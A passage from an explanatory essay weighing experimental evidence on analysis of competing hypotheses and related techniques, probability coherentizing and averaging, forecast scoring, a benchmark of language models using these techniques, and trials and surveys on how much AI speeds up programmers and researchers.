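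The trial is limited because it used one problem with one right answer, and because most analysts' probabilities contained so little information about the tribes that a real difference between the groups would have been hard to detect. The untrained analysts were also told to consider all the hypotheses, name the most diagnostic evidence and explain why they had rejected the alternatives, and 16 of the 25 drew a matrix without anyone suggesting it. So the trial compared the full technique, taught in a half-day course, with a short prompt covering some of the same steps, and the group given the prompt did at least as well.

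### Does it reduce confirmation bias?

Heuer wanted above all to stop people from favouring evidence for what they already believe. Researchers can look for that bias even when nobody knows the right answer. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses*, Cheikes, Brown and colleagues (2004) used the 1989 explosion aboard the battleship USS Iowa, whose cause nobody has conclusively established. (Later papers usually cite the 2008 journal version, by Lehner and colleagues.) The 24 participants worked for a research company, and half had experience of intelligence analysis. They considered three explanations: a crewman had rammed the powder bags too hard, static electricity had caused a spark, or the gun captain had planted a device.

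The participants received 60 pieces of evidence in four batches and after each batch divided 100 points among the explanations. The early batches favoured ramming and sabotage, but much of the later evidence counted against both. To measure bias, the team correlated each person's confidence in an explanation with how strongly that person thought the next batch of evidence favoured it.

Among people with no experience of analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without the technique and 0.19 with it. Among those with experience it was 0.18 without and 0.30 with, a difference that could easily be chance. The result for inexperienced people is the best evidence in the technique's favour, but it is weak because it compares seven people with five. The team did not set out to recruit analysts, so the split by experience arose by chance. The significance test also treated nine correlations from the same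 few people as independent.

In a less noticed result, participants sometimes misread neutral evidence as supporting or contradicting an explanation. People using the technique did this at least as often as the others, but the technique seems to have made their mistakes more balanced, since 53 of 101 favoured the explanation, compared with 61 of 78 in the other group. It also did not make people noticeably more willing to abandon their first choice. On average, both groups still ranked ramming first at the end.

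Later trials were larger but found no such benefit. Martha Whitesmith tested the version the Cabinet Office teaches British analysts, using a scenario based on the pre-war intelligence about Iraqi weapons. *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence* (Karvetski and Mandel, 2020) reports that the technique reduced neither confirmation bias nor the influence of the order in which evidence arrived. Only seven of Whitesmith's 46 participants worked in intelligence, and Whitesmith calculated that a trial of that size had less than a 50% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect.

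Maegherman and colleagues (2020) gave 191 law students a criminal case that pointed to a suspect's guilt and let them choose what further evidence to collect. *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation* (Dhami, Belton and colleagues, 2024) reports that students with and without training in analysis of competing hypotheses preferred questions that might clear the suspect, and became less sure of guilt. The technique therefore had little bias to remove. Only about a third of the trained students said they had used the matrix at all, so the trial is better evidence about teaching the technique than about using it.

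Dhami and colleagues gave 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets problems designed to show which evidence they used. Someone who counted only supporting evidence would choose one hypothesis, while someone who also counted contrary evidence would choose the other. Forty-one participants weighed both kinds of evidence, nine relied only on contrary evidence, and 12 relied only on supporting evidence, which is the fault that analysis of competing hypotheses is meant to correct. Most participants also changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed. The study had no comparison group, so it tested whether analysts have this bias but not whether the technique reduces it.

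The same paper also describes an experiment on the layout of the matrix, with 161 students and staff at a British university. With Heuer's layout, which lists the hypotheses across the top, 62 per cent chose the answer that suggests they had counted only supporting evidence, compared with 67 per cent of those who read the same information as prose. When the researchers gave each hypothesis its own row instead, the figure fell to 39 per cent. The team suggests that people find it easier to read along a row and finish with one hypothesis before starting the next. The researchers used only one problem and did not preregister the comparison, but anyone who draws a matrix can easily try the other layout.

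### Uncertain and repeated evidence

The tribe problem gave analysts exact and truthful figures, which real intelligence seldom does. Karvetski and Mandel therefore wrote six short cases with doubtful evidence and gave them to 227 Canadian graduates online. Participants had to judge whether the graffiti suspect in each case was a gang member or a street artist. The evidence was a background check that found one of these "likely" or "highly likely", plus claims from two informants, graded for reliability and credibility on NATO's scale.

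Nobody can calculate a single correct answer from words like "likely", so the researchers first asked the participants what probability they attached to each word and grade. They could then work out what each person's own figures implied. Suppose someone takes "likely" to mean 75 per cent, gives a weak informant a 55 per cent chance of being right, and gives a strong one 95 per cent. If the check and the weak informant both point to a street artist and the strong informant points to a gang member, the odds that the suspect is a street artist are

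(0.75/0.25) × (0.55/0.45) × (0.05/0.95) ≈ 0.19,

which is a probability of about 16 per cent.

The technique did not bring people's answers closer to the ones their own figures implied. Both groups were far too cautious. Their figures implied probabilities that were on average 33 percentage points away from 50–50, but their answers were only 13 points away after the researchers adjusted each pair to total 100 per cent. Each case also had a mirror image, with the same evidence pointing the other way, so a consistent person would have given mirrored answers. People's answers departed from this pattern by an average of 22 points with the technique and 18 without it, a difference of borderline statistical significance. People using the technique also gave weight to worthless evidence. A claim they considered no better than a coin toss still affected their matrix about a third as much as one they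 considered certain.

These participants were not analysts, and their training consisted of one slide and some on-screen instructions. The trial also measured participants' consistency, not their accuracy. But it addresses the complaint that earlier trials had used only exact numbers.

Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) tested people before and after they used the technique. According to Karvetski and Mandel's summary, the participants' probabilities became less coherent and were no more accurate than a control group's. Participants also tended to count two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence, and did so even more when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. An analyst could easily make the same mistake with the rows in the Hanoi matrix that might all have reflected a single tendency to slip.

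The rating scale is another source of inconsistency. Mandel and colleagues give an imaginary example in which three analysts agree about the evidence but reach different conclusions. All three think that five items count mildly against hypothesis A and that three items count more strongly against B. They each rate the five items −1, so A totals −5, but they differ over how strong an item must be to earn a −2. The first analyst rates all three items against B −2, for a total of −6, and so prefers A. The second rates two of them −2 and one −1, which makes a tie. The third rates all three −1, for a total of −3, and prefers B. (The paper prints the first and third analysts' preferences the wrong way round.)

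### Two reviews with opposite verdicts

In 2017 Stephen Coulthart reviewed the evidence on 12 core techniques and judged analysis of competing hypotheses effective, with "a highly credible evidence base". In 2024 John Wilcox and David Mandel reviewed seven papers on six experiments and concluded that the technique has little or no overall benefit and may do harm, although parts of it might help. They advised agencies against requiring analysts to learn or use it.

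The dates explain part of the difference, because five of the six experiments appeared after Coulthart's review. The earlier evidence was slight and open to more than one reading. For example, the Federation of American Scientists (2006) reported that an early comparison by Robert Folker, an Air Force sergeant, had found a significant advantage for the technique over less formal approaches. Cheikes and colleagues call the same results mixed, because the technique helped analysts solve one problem but not another. Mandel and colleagues consider Coulthart's conclusion unwarranted even on the evidence of the time, because the studies were small, hardly any measured accuracy, and the Iowa experiment had found no effect on experienced analysts.

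Wilcox and Mandel's verdict also deserves some scrutiny because Mandel helped to run three of the six experiments they reviewed. Charles Twardy, in notes on the review at the web-annotation service Hypothesis (2024), counts only 69 intelligence analysts across the six experiments, with 12, 50 and 7 in three of the samples and none in the others. Twardy also suggests that analysts may show little confirmation bias because Heuer's ideas have circulated for decades. If so, the untrained groups had already absorbed part of the method, and the trials would understate its value. Nobody has tested this, and it would be hard to find analysts who had never encountered the ideas.

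The trials appear to rule out a large gain in accuracy on small, well-defined problems. They have not shown that the technique harms judgement, because the differences in accuracy were small or uncertain. The one encouraging result on confirmation bias, Heuer's main concern, comes from 12 people. No trial from 2025 or 2026 seems to have changed these conclusions, and apparently nobody has compared how well language models judge such problems with and without the technique.

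### The defence from transparency

Defenders reply that accuracy is the wrong test. Kristian Gustafson, who teaches intelligence studies at Brunel University and has advised the Cabinet Office, argues in an essay for Centrum Balticum that structured techniques are "thinking tools". On this view, they are valuable mainly because other people can follow the reasoning. A military commander can see the assumptions and alternatives behind an assessment, and an agency can review old assessments and learn from its mistakes.

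Leaving an audit trail was always part of the case for the technique. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer recommends it for controversial issues on which analysts want such a record. But he also calls it a "surprisingly effective, proven process", and the American government's primer makes a similar claim without citing evidence, as Mandel and colleagues point out. Defenders who now say that accuracy was never the main aim are therefore retreating from what promoters used to promise.

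The British trial partly tests the audit trail, because Dhami and colleagues compared what the analysts wrote down with what they concluded. All 25 analysts who used the technique left a matrix that could be checked, but nine of them reached a conclusion that didn't match it. In the untrained group, only 16 of the 25 left enough working to check, and all 16 had followed it. The technique put more reasoning on paper, but a reviewer who relied on the matrix would often have been misled about why the analyst reached that conclusion. Only one of the 25 analysts who used the technique applied the rating scale consistently from one piece of evidence to the next, compared with four of the nine untrained analysts whose scoring the researchers could judge.

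An auditor also has to know which version of the method the analyst used, because different versions go by the same name. Dhami and colleagues note that a British defence manual tells analysts to score from 0 to 4 how likely each piece of evidence would be if the hypothesis were true, and to add up the scores. That departs from Heuer's rule and is arguably an improvement.

None of these trials tested the claim made in the method's defence, that a matrix helps a second person find mistakes. Researchers could plant an error in an assessment, give it to some reviewers as a matrix and to others as ordinary prose, and count how many in each group find it. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but untested. Gustafson suggests that structured analysis may explain why American and British agencies foresaw Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 when French and German agencies did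 not. But the agencies also differed in many other ways, including what their sources could tell them.

The other common defence is that the technique is meant for messy problems with plentiful, contradictory evidence, not for calculating probabilities about tribes. Mandel and colleagues reply that they see no reason why it should help with hard problems when it fails on easy ones. That is only partly convincing, because a checklist may help someone remember 60 items even if it is useless for remembering four. In the tribe problem, the early steps could add little because the researchers had supplied the hypotheses, and nearly everyone in both groups listed all four.

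Some of the other experiments were messier. The Iowa problem had 60 items and conflicting experts, the graffiti cases had doubtful informants, and the law students chose their own evidence. The technique showed no clear advantage in any of them, except among inexperienced people. Kretz and colleagues did look at how many hypotheses people thought of, in a small study of 27 junior engineers. Dhami and colleagues report that those who used the technique did not consistently do better than those who used one of two other methods. But neither of those methods is mainly for testing hypotheses, and some people in the comparison group already knew the technique and may have used it.

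The matrix has been tested even less in groups, although Heuer thought it would help colleagues find exactly where they disagreed. Convertino and colleagues (2008) had nine groups of three students use a shared version. Confirmation bias persisted in every group and was stronger where members had started with similar beliefs. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the matrix helped, but the result suggests that people should fill one in with someone who disagrees with them.

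### What carries over to disputes about AI

People who argue about AI face a harder task than most of these participants did, because nobody gives them a complete list of hypotheses. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, the two original papers offered three explanations, but a fourth fitted the Hanoi results best. Listing rival explanations may well be the most valuable step in such a case, but the trials provide almost no evidence about whether the technique helps people do it.

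People assessing AI also have to estimate the likelihoods themselves. The analysts who rated evidence so well had written descriptions giving the percentage of each tribe with each feature, so they could see that a feature shared by 90 per cent of one tribe and 10 per cent of another was worth attention. Nobody can look up how often a model that could not reason would make its first mistake near move 40. People may still benefit from noticing that a headline result fits every explanation, because that takes only a rough judgement. But the correlation of 0.68 found with the tribes doesn't show how well people would rate the rest of the evidence about AI.

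The weaknesses are more likely to carry over to disputes about AI. Neglecting base rates matters there because a usable base rate is often available. For example, Google DeepMind's agent correctly solved 13 Erdős problems that were listed as open, but eight of them already had a published solution. Early in 2026, someone judging a similar announcement could have started from about a 5 in 13 chance that a correct solution was new, then adjusted for the details. Later models have probably changed that figure.

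Repeated evidence is also common. A company's launch post, six news stories about it and three benchmarks that test much the same skill can fill ten rows of a matrix with only one or two findings. People kept double-counting even when researchers made the overlap obvious, so a note in the margin may not be enough, and merging the rows is safer.

The technique might help more in disputes about AI, because the people involved may have more bias to correct than the British and Dutch analysts did. The participants had no reason to care which tribe a fictional prisoner came from, whereas people who argue about AI have often taken a public position or work for a company whose product is in question. But people with a stake can also skew their ratings to suit the conclusion they want, and no trial has tested the technique on them.

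In AI disputes, unlike in most intelligence problems, somebody can often run another test. That makes Heuer's last step, naming future observations that would change the conclusion, more useful here than it was for the prisoner. In the British trial, 18 of the 25 analysts using the technique named at least one such observation, for a total of 68. Dhami and colleagues judged that 22 would have supported the analyst's conclusion, 19 would have counted against it, and 27 could have done either, depending on the circumstances. Both sides of a dispute could have claimed those 27 as support afterwards.

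## Evidence for other techniques and for statistical methods

A 2023 review found experimental support for brainstorming and devil's advocacy, but none for analysis of competing hypotheses. That support came mainly from research on creativity and group decisions, not from intelligence agencies. The clearest gains in measured accuracy have come from statistical methods, in which researchers adjust and average people's probability estimates or score their forecasts against what happened.

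### Brainstorming and devil's advocacy

To test brainstorming fairly, researchers compare a group's ideas with the combined ideas of the same number of people working alone, counting duplicates once. The people working alone usually produce more ideas, partly because only one member of a group can speak at a time. Coulthart's doctoral dissertation, *Improving the Analysis of Foreign Affairs*, sampled the research literature and also concluded that working face to face makes people less creative. A small experiment with 21 graduate students supported this conclusion.

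People who disagree about AI should therefore write down their explanations separately before they meet. This could help when neither side has proposed the best explanation, as happened with slips in the Tower of Hanoi. But a longer list of explanations is useful only if it includes the right one, and counting ideas does not test whether it does.

Coulthart also concluded that conflict tends to improve analysis, although the experiment with students did not confirm this. The evidence on staged conflict is mixed. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2016), by Artner, Girven and Bruce, cites studies in which a devil's advocate failed to make people re-examine their assumptions, and sometimes made them more confident in their existing view. One of these studies, by Charlan Nemeth and colleagues, found that someone who really disagreed prompted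 more original thinking than an assigned devil's advocate did.

Disputes about AI have plenty of real dissenters, so nobody needs to pretend to be one. For example, Apple's team removed the impossible River Crossing puzzles from their paper only after critics pointed them out.

In Coulthart's survey of 80 analysts at one American agency, a third said they never used the techniques. Nearly everyone Artner and colleagues interviewed said that many analysts find the techniques too slow, but Coulthart found no significant link between time pressure and use. Training and a belief that the techniques were worthwhile were better predictors of use.

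### Flexible procedures

A fixed sequence of steps may be part of the problem. *Flexible versus structured support for reasoning* (Stromer-Galley, Rossini and colleagues, 2021) compared three groups of American graduates recruited online. One group reasoned without help, another followed a technique with a set order of steps, and the third used TRACE, a web application that supports reasoning without fixing the order. The TRACE group produced the best reasoning.

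The team had built TRACE themselves, and they measured the quality of people's reasoning rather than their accuracy. They also later found that a few participants had been able to write comments on a shared source document, which affected 40 answers in one comparison condition. Still, good reasoning is some guide to accuracy. When other researchers showed people pairs of arguments, experts picked the one that supported the more accurate solution about 74 per cent of the time, and novices about 62 per cent.

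Rigid formats can also be hard to use. *An Empirical Evaluation of Structured Argumentation Using the Toulmin Argument Formalism* describes an experiment with a format that separates a claim from its evidence and from the reasoning that links them. The format helped people evaluate and explain the argument in one article but not in another. Participants found the format difficult to use, and the diagrams they drew of the same article differed greatly.

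### Wider thinking and inflated probabilities

Artner and colleagues read 63 papers by American intelligence agencies from 2013 and 2014, of which 18 showed signs of a structured technique, most often alternative scenarios. Those 18 covered a wider range of outcomes than the rest, in which analysts tended to assume that present trends would continue. But analysts may have chosen scenarios for topics that already had several plausible outcomes. The reviewers also knew which papers had used a technique, and they did not check whether any of the papers had turned out to be right.

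All 18 papers dealt with what might happen in the future. Most disputes about what AI can do now are instead what the reviewers call "puzzles", questions about the past or present that enough evidence would answer. The reviewers recommend diagnostic techniques such as assumption checks for puzzles, but none of the 18 papers used any technique on one.

Considering more outcomes can make judgements worse. Artner and colleagues cite two experiments by the psychologist Philip Tetlock in which people who developed scenarios made less accurate predictions. Heuer and Pherson reply that agencies use scenarios to prepare policymakers for several futures, not to predict which one will happen. That defence is fair, but it does not help someone who needs to know which explanation is true.

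One likely reason for the loss of accuracy is that people judge an event more probable when someone divides it into parts. Mandel and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which students estimated the chance of a terrorist attack. Other estimates were for an attack by al-Qaeda and an attack by anyone else, which together make up the same event. On average, the estimates for the two parts added up to 2.4 times the estimate for the whole.

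The British analysts made the same mistake, giving the four tribes probabilities that added up to well over 100 per cent. When the researchers asked them only whether the prisoner came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to about 98 per cent in the untrained group and 95 per cent in the trained one. Checking the total is therefore more important when there are more hypotheses.

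### Making probabilities add up

Coherentizing means adjusting someone's probabilities so that they obey the rules of probability while changing them as little as possible. Suppose an analyst gives four hypotheses probabilities of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. If exactly one of the hypotheses must be true, the total should be 1, but here it is 1.2. The method used by Mandel and colleagues finds the set of probabilities that adds up to 1 and has the smallest sum of squared changes. For n hypotheses with stated probabilities y₁ to yₙ, the adjusted values are

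xᵢ = yᵢ − (total − 1)/n,

unless this would make one of them negative, in which case the calculation takes more work. In the example, the excess of 0.2 is shared equally, so each hypothesis loses 0.05 and the result is 0.15, 0.25, 0.35 and 0.25.

This adjustment cut the British analysts' mean error from 0.23 to 0.15. Simply dividing each probability by the total worked slightly better, with an error of 0.13.

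Neither adjustment uses new information about the prisoner or changes the ranking of the hypotheses, so an analyst who thought the wrong tribe was most likely would still think so afterwards. Estimates of 97 per cent for the wrong tribe and 1 per cent for each of the others would be coherent and need no adjustment.

The method also assumes that exactly one hypothesis is true. Using it to compare explanations for all of Apple's results together would be a mistake, because the models may have failed different puzzles for different reasons.

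### What averaging adds

Mandel and colleagues then averaged the adjusted probabilities of all 50 analysts. This reduced the error to 0.09, 61 per cent below the original 0.23. But when they treated computer-generated random answers the same way, averaging cut the error about as much.

Averaging improves random answers because it cancels out extremes. One random answer might give the Acanda 70 per cent and another 5 per cent, but the average of many adjusted answers is close to 25 per cent for each tribe. This average has a mean error of about 0.135, compared with 0.21 for a single adjusted random answer. An average can therefore be much more accurate than the individual answers, even when they are all random. The 50 analysts together did only about as well as someone who ignored the evidence and copied the tribes' shares of the population.

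As the researchers averaged more analysts' answers, the resulting ranking of the tribes came closer to the correct order. This did not happen with random answers, so it is evidence that the analysts knew something about the tribes. But the 61 per cent figure mostly reflects the removal of inflated totals and extreme answers.

Small groups provided most of the benefit. Adding a second analyst and then a third each produced a significant improvement, but no later addition did. The researchers also tried giving more weight to people whose original answers were more coherent. Someone who answered 50 per cent for all four tribes, for example, got about 8 per cent of the weight of someone whose answers added up to 100 per cent. This weighting did slightly worse than a plain average. It had worked well in earlier research on general knowledge, perhaps because people who knew more facts gave more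 coherent answers, but everyone had the same facts in the tribe problem.

Averaging works less well when people make the same mistakes. If each person's error has variance σ², and the errors of any two people have correlation ρ, the variance of the average of n people's errors is

σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ)/n].

If people's errors are independent (correlation ρ = 0), averaging three people's estimates removes two-thirds of the error variance. If ρ were 0.5, to take an illustrative value, averaging three estimates would remove one-third and averaging 50 would remove only 49 per cent. Fifty commentators who have all read the same launch post are likely to share its errors, so three people who have looked at different evidence may produce a better average.

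### Training and scoring forecasters

Training in probability can also help. Mandel and colleagues mention an earlier study in which intelligence analysts improved after learning to draw "natural sampling trees", which replace percentages with counts of people. Applied to the tribe problem, a tree might start with 1,000 people: 50 Acanda, 200 Bango, 300 Conda and 450 Dengo. The numbers under 40 would be 5, 20, 270 and 405. An analyst can see at once that 405 of the 700 people under 40, or 58 per cent, are Dengo, although the Conda are just as likely to be under 40. The counts already reflect each tribe's share of the population, so that share is hard to forget.

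IARPA, the American intelligence agencies' research arm, tested training on a much larger scale in public forecasting tournaments. Volunteers estimated the chances of political and economic events, and the organisers scored them once the outcomes were known. Barbara Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues randomly assigned some volunteers to short training in probability and some to teams. Training and teamwork each improved accuracy, and putting the best forecasters together in teams improved it further. Mandel and colleagues note that those forecasters also gave more coherent answers on unrelated problems.

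Tournaments of this kind commonly use the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecast of 70 per cent scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it does not, and lower scores are better. If someone believes the probability is p but reports q, the score they should expect is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q².

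This is lowest when q = p, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The score gives them little reason to exaggerate for attention or to hedge by saying 50 per cent.

Scores also give people the feedback that Gustafson considers crucial to accuracy. Reviewers cannot score a capability claim that has no stated probability, such as "this model can do research mathematics".

### How well calibrated are intelligence forecasts?

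In a 2014 study, Mandel and Alan Barnes compared intelligence analysts' strategic forecasts with what later happened. The analysts were underconfident, tending to give probabilities too close to 50 per cent. Mandel and Barnes found that they could remove much of this bias afterwards by moving the probabilities closer to 0 or 100 per cent.

One common way to correct underconfident forecasts is to raise the odds to a power. If the power is 2, a forecast of 70 per cent, or odds of 7 to 3, becomes odds of 49 to 9, or about 84 per cent. The right power depends on how underconfident the forecasters have been, so choosing it requires a record of their past forecasts and the outcomes. The same correction would make overconfident forecasts worse.

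An average opinion may need sharpening even if each person's opinion is well calibrated. Suppose three people start from even odds, each sees a different piece of independent evidence, and each concludes that a hypothesis is 70 per cent likely. Their average is 70 per cent, but someone who had seen all three pieces would multiply the odds, (7/3)³, to get about 12.7 to 1, or 93 per cent. If all three had seen the same evidence, 70 per cent would be right. Anyone sharpening an average opinion about AI therefore needs to know how much evidence the people share.

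American agencies have also used a classified prediction market in which all participants can see the analysts' combined forecasts. Mandel and colleagues report a 2018 comparison by Bradley Stastny and Paul Lehner in which the market was substantially more accurate than conventional intelligence reports on the same questions. Mandel later disputed the comparison because the reports did not state usable probabilities. Readers had to infer them, and what they inferred closely matched their own opinions.

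### Language models with a library of techniques

Nearly all this research tested people, but *Before the Action* (Zhong, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested structured techniques on language models. Its benchmark, HypoArena, has 988 cases drawn from scientific papers, company accounts with analysts' commentary, reports on computer failures and official accident investigations. An AI system removed the conclusions from each document and left the facts. The model being tested then had to propose hypotheses worth investigating.

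Fifteen models attempted every case twice, once answering directly and once with the option of using a library of 12 techniques, including analysis of competing hypotheses, an assumptions check, brainstorming and devil's advocacy. They could apply several techniques in sequence. This comparison addresses a gap in the trials with people, which had provided little evidence on whether techniques help anyone think of hypotheses.

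Another language model, Seed 2.0 Pro, judged the results by comparing two sets of hypotheses for the same case and deciding which was better on qualities such as grounding in the facts, insight and breadth. It judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, to cancel any bias toward the set it read first. The researchers turned the wins, losses and ties into ratings like those used in chess. The model also gave each set separate marks from 1 to 5.

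| Model | Change in rating with techniques | Comparisons won, without and with (per cent) | Average mark, without and with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | +88 | 12, 21 | 4.08, 4.02 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +27 | 27, 32 | 4.46, 4.46 |
| GLM-5.1 | +19 | 60, 60 | 4.56, 4.53 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +9 | 59, 60 | 4.59, 4.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +7 | 72, 74 | 4.69, 4.73 |
| GLM-5 | +7 | 36, 36 | 4.44, 4.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | +6 | 71, 73 | 4.73, 4.73 |
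| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6 | 24, 24 | 4.29, 4.17 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | +3 | 40, 39 | 4.38, 4.28 |
| Qwen 3.6 Max | 0 | 44, 42 | 4.51, 4.45 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | −5 | 26, 24 | 4.24, 4.13 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −28 | 18, 13 | 4.13, 4.00 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −39 | 38, 30 | 4.24, 4.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | −44 | 48, 38 | 4.36, 4.23 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −58 | 72, 57 | 4.61, 4.53 |

In the comparisons, nine models gained rating points with the techniques and six lost them (Qwen by less than half a point), but the average change was almost exactly zero. On the 1-to-5 scale, the techniques lowered the marks of 12 models, left two unchanged and raised only Claude Sonnet 4.6's. Even Kimi K2.5, which gained most in the comparisons, received slightly lower marks. A model's initial performance did not predict whether the techniques would help it.

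The type of case seems to have mattered more. In accident investigations, 12 of the 15 models gained rating points, while in biomedicine 13 lost them. The accident cases required several hypotheses and the biomedical cases only one, so techniques that widen the search may have helped only where answers got credit for breadth. Zhong and colleagues also found that some models using the techniques worked out many possibilities but left most out of their final answers. Either could explain the pattern, and the experiment did not distinguish between them.

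The researchers checked the AI judge against human experts, who made 1,500 comparisons in three of the six subjects. Their overall rankings of the models agreed closely, though much less so in biomedicine than in finance. A second AI judge produced a similar ranking, but agreed with the first on only about two-thirds of individual comparisons. This check covered only the answers written without techniques, so it does not show whether another judge would have found the same gains and losses.

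The judge decided which hypotheses looked better, but no one measured whether they included the true cause. The accident cases would allow a more direct test, because investigators later published a probable cause for many of them. Researchers could count how often that cause appears on a model's list of hypotheses with and without the techniques, while limiting the list's length so that a model could not succeed by naming everything.

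### Methods that need known answers

People can brainstorm separately, invite real dissent, adjust their probabilities so that they add up, and average them even in a dispute that never resolves, but they cannot then check whether these methods made them more accurate in that dispute. Mandel and colleagues could measure the gains from adjusting and averaging only because the tribe problem had a correct answer. They used a single problem, so the size of the gains may not carry over to others.

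Brier scores and corrections for underconfidence need known answers. To score a probability that "AI truly understands mathematics", the parties would first have to agree what counts as understanding. They can more easily score a probability that a particular Erdős solution is new, or that a named model will solve the ten-disk Tower of Hanoi under stated conditions. They could also forecast test results before anyone runs the tests, which would build a track record even if the larger dispute continues.

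That record could help others decide whose opinion to give more weight on unanswered questions. But someone may be well calibrated about Erdős problems and badly calibrated about hacking or biology, so the record should come from questions as close as possible to the one in dispute. Building such a record is hardest for claims about unreleased models, because outsiders may never see the results needed to score anyone.

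## Does AI make programmers and AI researchers faster?

Before the first careful trial of AI coding tools in 2025, the researchers asked experts to forecast the result and offered them money for accuracy. Economists expected AI to cut the time programmers spent on a task by 39 per cent, machine-learning experts expected 38 per cent, and the programmers themselves expected 24 per cent. With AI, the tasks took 19 per cent longer. People now quote speedups from 4 per cent to twelvefold. Much of that spread comes from measuring different things in different groups at different times, and several of the figures are people's estimates of their own speed.

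### Two randomized trials

METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, ran the trial. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, describe how they recruited 16 developers who had worked on large open-source projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, which took two hours on average, and only then did a simulated coin flip decide whether the developer could use AI on each one. Some earlier experiments had counted lines of code or finished pieces of work, and AI can raise those counts without getting more done. Fixing the tasks first avoids this. The team measured

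S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI forbidden) − 1.

Over 246 tasks, the developers took 19 per cent longer with AI (S = +0.19), with a confidence interval from 2 to 39 per cent longer. Their speed was therefore 1/(1 + S), or about 0.84 times their normal pace. Afterwards they believed AI had cut their time by 20 per cent, which would have meant working at 1.25 times their normal pace.

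Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible reasons for the slowdown and found evidence for five. Many of these were specific to the setting, where programmers worked on code they already knew well, in projects that averaged more than a million lines and had strict standards. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now very old. The slowdown is therefore weak evidence about programmers today, but the gap between what the participants believed and what the researchers measured is still a reason to distrust self-reports.

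In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, in which ten of the original developers and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. The new recruits took 4 per cent less, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. Some people online then said METR had found an 18 per cent productivity boost, a misreading that *METR's developer productivity research* (2026) corrects. The 18 per cent figure comes from ten people, and its interval includes the possibility of no effect.

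METR called the results unreliable. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Other people declined to take part, which became more likely when METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. One participant finished none of the tasks where AI was forbidden. People who ran several AI agents at once also found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks its estimates are likely to be too low, because the missing tasks and people are probably the ones AI helps most.

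### Asking people how much faster they are

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 software engineers, researchers, founders and other technical workers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR also asked in three different ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers were only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

Both answers can be right. Suppose someone used to finish 20 tasks a month, each worth one unit. With AI they finish 60, but the extra 40 are things like a nicer chart, worth a quarter of a unit each. They finish three times as many tasks, but the total value rises from 20 units to 30, which is 1.5 times as much.

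The survey also has a selection problem, since only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed replied. Seven respondents put the gain in value at tenfold or more in at least two answers. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

Anthropic surveys its staff too. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that the staff's estimate of how much AI speeds up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in seven months. METR (2026) had criticised one of these surveys for its small sample, framing and coarse answer options, and found that Anthropic counted a missing answer as a negative one.

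Lifland and colleagues, who forecast AI progress for the AI Futures Project, accept that staff probably exaggerate how much AI speeds them up, but argue that the trend is still informative unless the exaggeration has grown. Whether this is right depends on the form the exaggeration takes. They track the speedup minus one, which rose from 0.25 to 3. If staff always doubled this excess, its growth rate would be unaffected. But the developers in METR's first trial overstated their speed itself by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 divided by 0.84). Dividing Anthropic's two speedup figures, 1.25 and 4, by the same factor gives 0.84 and 2.7. The rise is still large, but it starts from a slowdown, so the excess is negative at first and has no doubling time to extrapolate.

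### From lines of code to research

Anthropic also publishes figures that do not rely on its staff's own sense of their speed. *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (Infobae, 2026) cites a securities filing which reports that engineers contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. That estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

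Neither share measures a speedup. If the 26 per cent took no staff time and everything else went at the old pace, staff would do 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as much work. Becker and colleagues had avoided measures like the code count.

In July 2026 Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what the code implied about research. He started from an earlier Anthropic figure, that contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. His simplest model is a standard one from economics, in which research output Y depends on the amount of code c and the amount of everything else o:

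Y = c^β × o^(1−β).

Here β is the share of their time that researchers spent coding before AI. If code output grows by a factor M and nothing else changes, each researcher's total output grows by

U = M^β.

With M = 8 and β = 0.5, U is the square root of 8, or 2.83.

The simple model sets the elasticity of substitution, σ, at 1. This parameter measures how well extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa shows that the choice of σ hardly matters when M is close to 8. U is 2.75 if σ is 0.5 and 2.91 if σ is 2. But U depends heavily on β, which Kwa fixed at 0.5 because that was roughly the median of what colleagues found reasonable. If β were 0.3, U would be 1.9, and if it were 0.7, U would be 4.3.

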